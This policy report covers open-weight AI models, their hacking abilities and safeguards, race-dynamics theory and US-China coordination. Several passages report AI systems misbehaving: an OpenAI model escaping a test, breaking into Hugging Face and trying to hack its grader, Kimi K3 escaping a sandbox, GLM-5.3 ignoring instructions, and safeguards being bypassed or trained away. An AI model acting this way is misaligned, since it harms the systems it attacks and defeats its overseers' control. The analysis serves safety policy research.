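For the developers closest to the frontier, chips probably matter most, because without them developers can't use what they learn by other means. Published methods and the developers' own engineering probably come next, followed by distillation, which could turn out to matter more than either. American open weights matter much less than these. Hiring is impossible to rank because nobody has measured its effect. This ranking is a judgement from incomplete evidence, and it would have been different in 2023, when Llama gave many developers their first good model to work with.

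Open release can also slow a follower down. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that publishes its weights loses some of that feedback to other companies that host the model. If this kind of training becomes important, a Chinese developer that wants to catch up will have another reason to keep its best model closed.

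## Whether released weights make AI safer or harder to control

If open-weight models stay a few months behind closed ones, anyone will soon be able to download models with roughly the capabilities that closed developers restrict today. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Supporters of release reply that defenders need models they control. There is now evidence for both claims, though much more of it concerns hacking than any other danger.

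### What defenders and researchers gain

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, this was a Z.ai model, which Hugging Face could run without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

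Closed developers can exempt trusted defenders from such restrictions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it.

Open models are also good enough to help with security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on investigating incidents and finding software flaws. It did about as well as leading American models and cost roughly half as much to run.

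Some safety research needs weights too, including part of AISI's own work. For example, researchers have to be able to alter a model to find out whether someone could strip its safeguards. But safety research doesn't always need a frontier model. Several of the most useful experiments have used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so research is a better argument for publishing moderately capable models than for publishing the best ones.

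Supporters of release also say that no single company's failure can cut off everyone who uses open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Fable and Mythos models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it suddenly switched both models off for everybody. People running an open model on their own machines would have kept their access, but they would also have had to find and install any safety fix themselves, which many people don't do.

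### What the developer can no longer do

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer monitor or ban the people who run their own copies, or filter their requests. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that users with the weights can often reverse this training easily. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible".

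Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers have reported similar results for other Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro only occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

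Developers could build better safeguards into open models, but users could still remove them. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism. The test compared how willing closed and open models were to help terrorists, and how much help they could give. The results were poor for both kinds. Open models that users had modified to remove the safeguards had almost none left.

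### How well open models can hack

A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it has dangerous abilities. The British and American governments jointly tested K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. They also ran K3 through the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used for earlier models. For GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own ExploitBench score. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) compared the model's success at building exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview.

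| Open model | Test | Open model's result | Closed models' result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Exploits that take full control, 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average, for the most capable | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Average progress in the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5, for the most capable | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Complete 32-step attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the two most reliable | UK AISI and CAISI |
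| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0%, for Mythos 5 | Baptista and Chen |
| GLM-5.3 | Exploits built in 410 attempts | 50 | 56, for Mythos Preview | Blanco |

The testers concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.3 is more capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

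These comparisons probably understate how useful open models are to criminals. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on. A criminal without special access must therefore choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that rarely does.

### Known misuse of open and closed models

The best documented AI cyberattack used a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. BISI, a British research institute, lists government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers among the targets. According to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*, 80% to 90% of the operation ran without direct human control, though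 only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Keeping the weights closed did not prevent this attack, but did allow Anthropic to notice it. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the requests. Lists of known incidents will therefore tend to underrepresent incidents involving open models.

There is less evidence of attacks with open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and either can be open, so the attack may not have involved open weights. Blanco reports that as of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects knew of no serious attack publicly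 attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. However, he campaigns for open models, and a month is not long for investigators to trace an attack, let alone identify the model used.

Both kinds of model have also escaped from tests. One was the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records another case, in which K3 used a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. K3 did no direct harm. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, such as the permissions an agent receives. This applies whether or not the weights are public.

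The American Action Forum, which opposes treating open models as the problem, calls the evidence of their added risks limited and sometimes speculative. That is a fair description of the harm so far, but the abilities in the table are new. GLM-5.2, which was still the best open model at hacking in June, was well behind K3.

### Why biology may need stricter rules than cyber security

A head start protects people only if they can put a countermeasure in place before attackers catch up. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers, so a lead of four to seven months may be enough. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

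After a flaw is found, though, someone still has to write the fix, and a hospital or factory with old equipment may take years to install it. Attackers also learn from the fix where the flaw was, which puts anyone who updates late at greater risk.

In biology, seven months would not be long enough even if everything went well. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than vaccines for any earlier disease, but still needed almost a year to get from the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals in Europe and America. Many poorer countries waited much longer for doses. Defenders could use the same AI models to design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people.

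An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, whereas someone making a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, some of which governments can restrict. Biological misuse is therefore likely to be rarer than hacking, but one success could do far more damage before anyone could stop it. That is a reason to accept less risk when releasing models that contain a lot of information about dangerous biology.

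It is less clear how much open models would help such an attacker. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and Moonshot published no test of biological risk when it launched K3.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since users can undo a model's refusals, some developers have tried to publish models that never learned the dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and tested the effect on an in-house set of real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers such a frank account unusual for a product launch.

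The cuts reduced the model's successes by about a tenth, but it was still far better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3%. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro had become much better at programming in general, and a model that can find flaws to fix can usually find flaws to attack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes it as K3 with a great deal of further training, so the cuts presumably limited what it learned in that training but didn't remove what K3 already knew. In AISI's December result, K3.1 Pro performed about as well on simulated attacks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted organisations. The cuts therefore did little to keep such abilities out of public hands.

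An attacker who wanted the lost abilities could also use another model. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. One company's restraint does little for public safety if a competitor releases a similar model without the same limits.

Filtering looks more promising for biology, where most users would not miss the removed knowledge. In the study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from Oxford, AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biological threats. The models did no worse at unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, filtering held up far better than earlier kinds of protection. Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author quoted by the University of Oxford, said such a model "had no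 basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering cannot be the only protection.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users, such as a laboratory working on vaccines. A developer could train a second model for them, but Anthropic points out that this would be far too expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a cheaper way of making both versions. They worked at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method has three main steps:

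1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on text about that subject, the training mostly changes the module and leaves the general weights alone.
3. After training, the developer keeps the module for trusted users or deletes it for everyone else.

Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on that subject, with little effect on general performance. The deleted knowledge was also hard to recover by retraining the model on malicious data. When the researchers instead trained a model normally and then tried to remove its dangerous knowledge, retraining restored nearly all of it.

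A developer could in principle publish the version without the modules and offer the full one to approved laboratories. But the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Larger models were also better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size.

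### Staged access and testing before release

A developer can also give defenders access to a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. For about two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. The company said it was assessing the risks and strengthening the safeguards during that time. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Fasano and colleagues still found the released model's safeguards easy to bypass.

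Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws but not to secure most of the software people use. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. A closed developer can also limit access for as long as it likes, whereas staged access to an open-weight model ends when the weights are released.

The interval before the weights are published can also give outside testers a chance to examine the model. The British and American governments released their joint assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot published the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. If they had found something alarming, they could have warned the public and asked Moonshot to wait, but they could not have stopped the release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, after the weights had been published.

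Even a thorough test covers only the model as it is on the day of the test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another company with enough compute and the right data could have tried the same. Testers of an open model therefore need to estimate what a well-funded user could turn it into, which is much harder than measuring what it can do now.

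### What a national ban could achieve

An American ban on Chinese open-weight models could stop American cloud companies from hosting them and large businesses from using them, but hackers abroad could still download them. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would not keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere either. Banning Chinese models might even have helped attackers by depriving Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate the break-in at the company.

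Washington has been reluctant to blacklist Chinese AI developers. By June 2026 a government panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response consisting of limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

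Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power could be one, because most people have to rent a model as large as K3 from a host, and hosts can watch for misuse and ban customers much as a closed developer can. These safeguards would not work against a government with its own data centre, or for models small enough to run on a laptop.

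Governments have more power over models that their own developers have not yet published. China's government has the most, because the best open models are Chinese. If China alone had stopped all new releases in December 2026, the next open models would have come mainly from American developers, whose best open model was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Defenders would have gained roughly that much time, but K3.1 Pro would have remained available.

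A rule that both the United States and China followed could gain more time and would cover most of the important developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of significant models developed in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain. But the rule would have to cover every developer near the frontier, since a single unrestricted release would give attackers what the others had withheld.

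Hedlin argues that Washington could more easily agree on such a rule with Beijing if American companies also published frontier open models, because both governments would then be accepting similar limits. Otherwise, an American proposal could look like a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also wants it to share new safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

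More American releases would also increase the number of powerful models that cannot be recalled, so the plan makes sense only if the safety standards work. Amodei, who wants a global testing requirement, wrote in the statement published by Anthropic that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Models would have to be tested before their weights were published, and a government would need the power to stop the release of any that failed.

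## What models of technology races say about leads and sharing

A rival may pull ahead while a developer is still testing its system. Researchers have built mathematical models of how much caution developers will choose under that pressure. They reduce a race to a few quantities, assume that everyone acts in their own interest, and calculate the result. The models help explain when a longer lead makes a race safer and which kinds of sharing do the same, but they can't predict what OpenAI or Moonshot will do.

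### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a model that several later ones extend. It makes five assumptions:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, meaning how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first and wins.
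4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can drop enough precautions to overtake. Because it starts *D* behind, its own safety must then be below *s* − *D*, and so must its payoff. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

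*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader gains nothing from a disaster, so it takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race. Its safety is therefore *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep safety at 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for holding back. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving the enmity to 0.25 has the same effect.

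The lead is measured relative to the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. It is therefore hard to judge how much a lead in months matters for safety without knowing how long the precautions take. Quicker safety methods would have the same effect as a longer lead. If full precautions took only five months, the same two-month lead would be 0.4.

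People on both sides of the policy dispute can use this formula. Amodei's remark that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead roughly matches its lead term, and the case for collaboration rests partly on reducing enmity. But a single policy can change both the lead and enmity. If chip controls lengthened a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. The formula also gives the same answer whichever country leads. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster has a strong reason to want an American lead, but if both countries see the other's victory that way, the same lead provides less safety.

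Sharing can help or hurt, depending on what the leader shares. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If it makes a believable promise to share its winnings, the follower loses less by coming second, which reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to such promises.

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random within some range, the average gap between first and second place is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

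### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or no one's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, in two hypothetical races between two teams. In the first, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill matters more than cutting corners. In the second, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5.

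| What each team knows | Hostile race, skill matters more | Less hostile race, skill matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it is relatively careful, while a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, a strong team will also take risks if it sees a rival close behind. But if the teams are less hostile, even a small visible lead can persuade the follower to hold back, which makes public knowledge safer than private knowledge in that case.

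This is a problem for advocates of transparency, but a limited one. The safest case in the race model requires developers not to know how capable their own AI systems are, and no company that tests its systems can be in that position. The model also covers only information about capability, not incident reports or shared safety methods, which are most of what Guterres has asked for.

### Bostrom's different answers for different kinds of openness

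In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 model, asked what a developer should be open about. His main concern was that publishing science and source code would narrow the gap between competitors near the end of a race to superintelligence, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their compute and data.

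A close race would remove the option of pausing. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start until the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose first place. The same problem arises if a safe AI is much slower than an unsafe one.

For Bostrom, whether to share science and code depends on timing. Ideas published long before the final stage of AI development would probably have spread anyway, so a developer might start open and close later. But one of the main reasons for being open is to make a believable promise to share the benefits, and a company that can close whenever it likes has not made one. OpenAI's move from publishing its research to selling closed models illustrates this problem. A frontier model's weights, which Bostrom was not writing about,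 probably belong with science and code, since rivals can build on them.

He thought openness about safety methods was "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outside critics are especially useful for safety because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability, where a weak product's faults soon become obvious.

He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but could also intensify the race. He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals, plans and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to hurry. He suggested that developers could strengthen this effect by owning shares in one another or working on joint projects.

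Bostrom also thought openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits of AI. But with more developers at the frontier, limits would be harder to agree on, and he judged that openness would probably increase existential risk overall. If algorithms were free and compute was the bottleneck, power would also tend to go to those already rich or powerful, since they could buy the most chips.

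### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. For two states, the chance that the first wins is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

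Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, *m* is decisiveness, and *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 99% when *m* is 50. States are therefore more tempted to cut corners in decisive races, which are usually more dangerous.

Luck also affects whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, public knowledge became more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* passed about 6, the point at which a 0.1 advantage gives roughly a 65% chance of winning.

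The missile race of the 1950s is one historical example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. They never proved their claims, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The Americans hurried to catch up, and in 1961 they learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this build-up. Disclosure had the opposite effect in 1957, when the public launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were close behind and started the space race. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, since other researchers might have classified them differently.

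Emery-Xu and colleagues think beliefs about decisiveness may matter too. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates improved, American scientists became more secretive and more willing to take risks. If the same applies to AI, exaggerated claims that superintelligence is close could make developers less careful.

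In the model, the danger also grows if losers of the race can cause disasters. Each state's precautions then do less to prevent a shared disaster, so each state takes fewer of them. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, because companies behind the leader also release powerful models.

### When a close race is safer than a long lead

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, disagree with the 2013 model about leads. In their model, each state chooses whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the dangers better. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state is unlikely to win even by deploying early, that state avoids risky deployment unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. But a trailing state that is both hostile and fairly capable may deploy early, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

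A hypothetical example shows how enmity can determine whether a laggard deploys early. Suppose the laggard expects its rival to win safely if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 35% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a 35% chance of losing to its rival. Winning is worth 1 to the laggard, a disaster is worth 0, and a win by its rival is worth 1 minus its enmity. With enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 and deploying is worth 0.42, so it deploys. With enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth 0.7 and deploying about 0.6, so it waits.

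There is some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind in a race. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They were playing for a prize, though, and a government deciding whether to risk a catastrophe might be more careful.

When competitors know each other's capabilities, a race is most dangerous if they are level, in both the 2013 model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues' model gives a different result mainly because its laggard can act before it understands the technology, and becomes safer as it learns. Chip controls may therefore make a race safer if they leave China too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if they leave it desperate and still able to deploy something powerful.

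The models' results also differ on safety research. In the 2013 model, making precautions easier to take always helps. Stafford and colleagues found that making the riskiest technology safer can increase the danger if states were not yet using it. For example, a state might use a weaker system with a 5% chance of disaster because a stronger one carries a 40% chance. If research cuts the stronger system's risk to 15% and the state switches to it, the chance of disaster triples. Bostrom's confidence in sharing safety methods therefore needs qualifying, at least for partial improvements to technologies that everyone avoids as too dangerous. If states already use the most dangerous version, making it safer is much more likely to help.

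A leader can also use sharing as a bargaining tool. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real developers release new models every few months and respond to one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows many rounds of development but assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that cut corners on safety.

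Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If either company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose that full-speed development raises a company's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, their formulas give these results:

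- Below a 5% yearly risk of disaster, the companies cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can last, depending on how each company expects the other to respond.
- Above 10%, pacing can last but racing cannot.

If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%. The companies in this model care only about profit, so they would accept risks that the public might find appalling. Companies that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier.

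A company might still be unable to tell whether its rival was really pacing. The 2013 model leaves out verification, and Fudenberg and Koh show why it matters. If companies keep new models private for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks, one can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a company can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay usually helps, but when the companies only partly trust each other it can at first make matters worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. The 2013 warning about information applies only to knowing how capable a rival is, which is different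 from knowing that it has stopped.

Most of the older models also have a single winner. Today, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models, and coming second for a few months is not a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states have little reason to cut corners on a fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do them little harm. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that racers may overestimate what they would gain by winning. The models are most relevant if one developer could gain a decisive advantage, or if governments believe one could.

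The 2013 model and its closest successors also leave out the benefits of using AI. In them, a delay does the public no harm, and publishing an AI system does not help a hospital or a small business. Bostrom considered these benefits and concluded that almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. He also noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly reduce deaths, even a short delay would matter to people alive today.

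## Whether rival companies and states can cooperate while they compete

In Fudenberg and Koh's race models, two companies can often keep an agreement to slow down if each quickly notices when the other breaks it. In 2026, American AI companies, their employees, and the US and Chinese governments all took steps towards cooperation, but few of these steps would let anyone notice cheating.

| Step | What it promised | What outsiders can check | What has happened |
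|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Nothing, because the governments agreed no joint text | One meeting |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing, since it was a request to Washington | Who signed, apart from anonymous signatories | Proposals for legislation |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Access for outside evaluators, much like an employee's | Whatever the evaluators report | Work had begun by November |
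| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Alerts about AI incidents | Only incidents that become public in some other way | No public word by mid-November on who would staff it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Audit results, if companies publish them | Six companies signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Little, without deadlines or common limits | Six countries and ten companies signed |

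### What AI company employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks only that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). These tools would include an international framework, because the signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each person gains by refusing to.

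The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list from the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how senior nearly a quarter of the early signatories were.

OpenAI's management supported the petition. Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape its language, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. His support makes OpenAI more likely to accept a slowdown, but a company with a large commercial stake in the rules also helped to write the petition asking for them.

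### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in September. He writes that he saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and because OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading its work. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

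Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make each model safe. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
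2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. This could fix a weakness of ordinary testing, in which outsiders see a model only when the developer is ready to show it. Evaluators who worked at a company every day would have a much better chance of discovering that it had secretly begun a larger training run.

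Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas evaluators invited by a company have only the powers it gives them. Their reports will be more convincing if they can publish bad news without permission and do not depend on one developer for their income.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

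Admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind, so the first step is the easiest to take alone. Amodei hopes it will spread through a "race to the top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says other companies then take an interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who pay for that growth may not be patient with a company that slows down while its rivals do not.

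### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei's second step has a legal problem, which he acknowledged in September when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, as they do price-fixing, without considering whether they had any benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised one another not to release stronger models before July, their customers would wait longer for better products and perhaps for lower prices. A court could easily see that as a limit on output. Executives can go to prison for the most serious offences, and customers who win a lawsuit can collect three times their losses.

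Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that anyone who thought competition too dangerous in an industry should take the matter to Congress.

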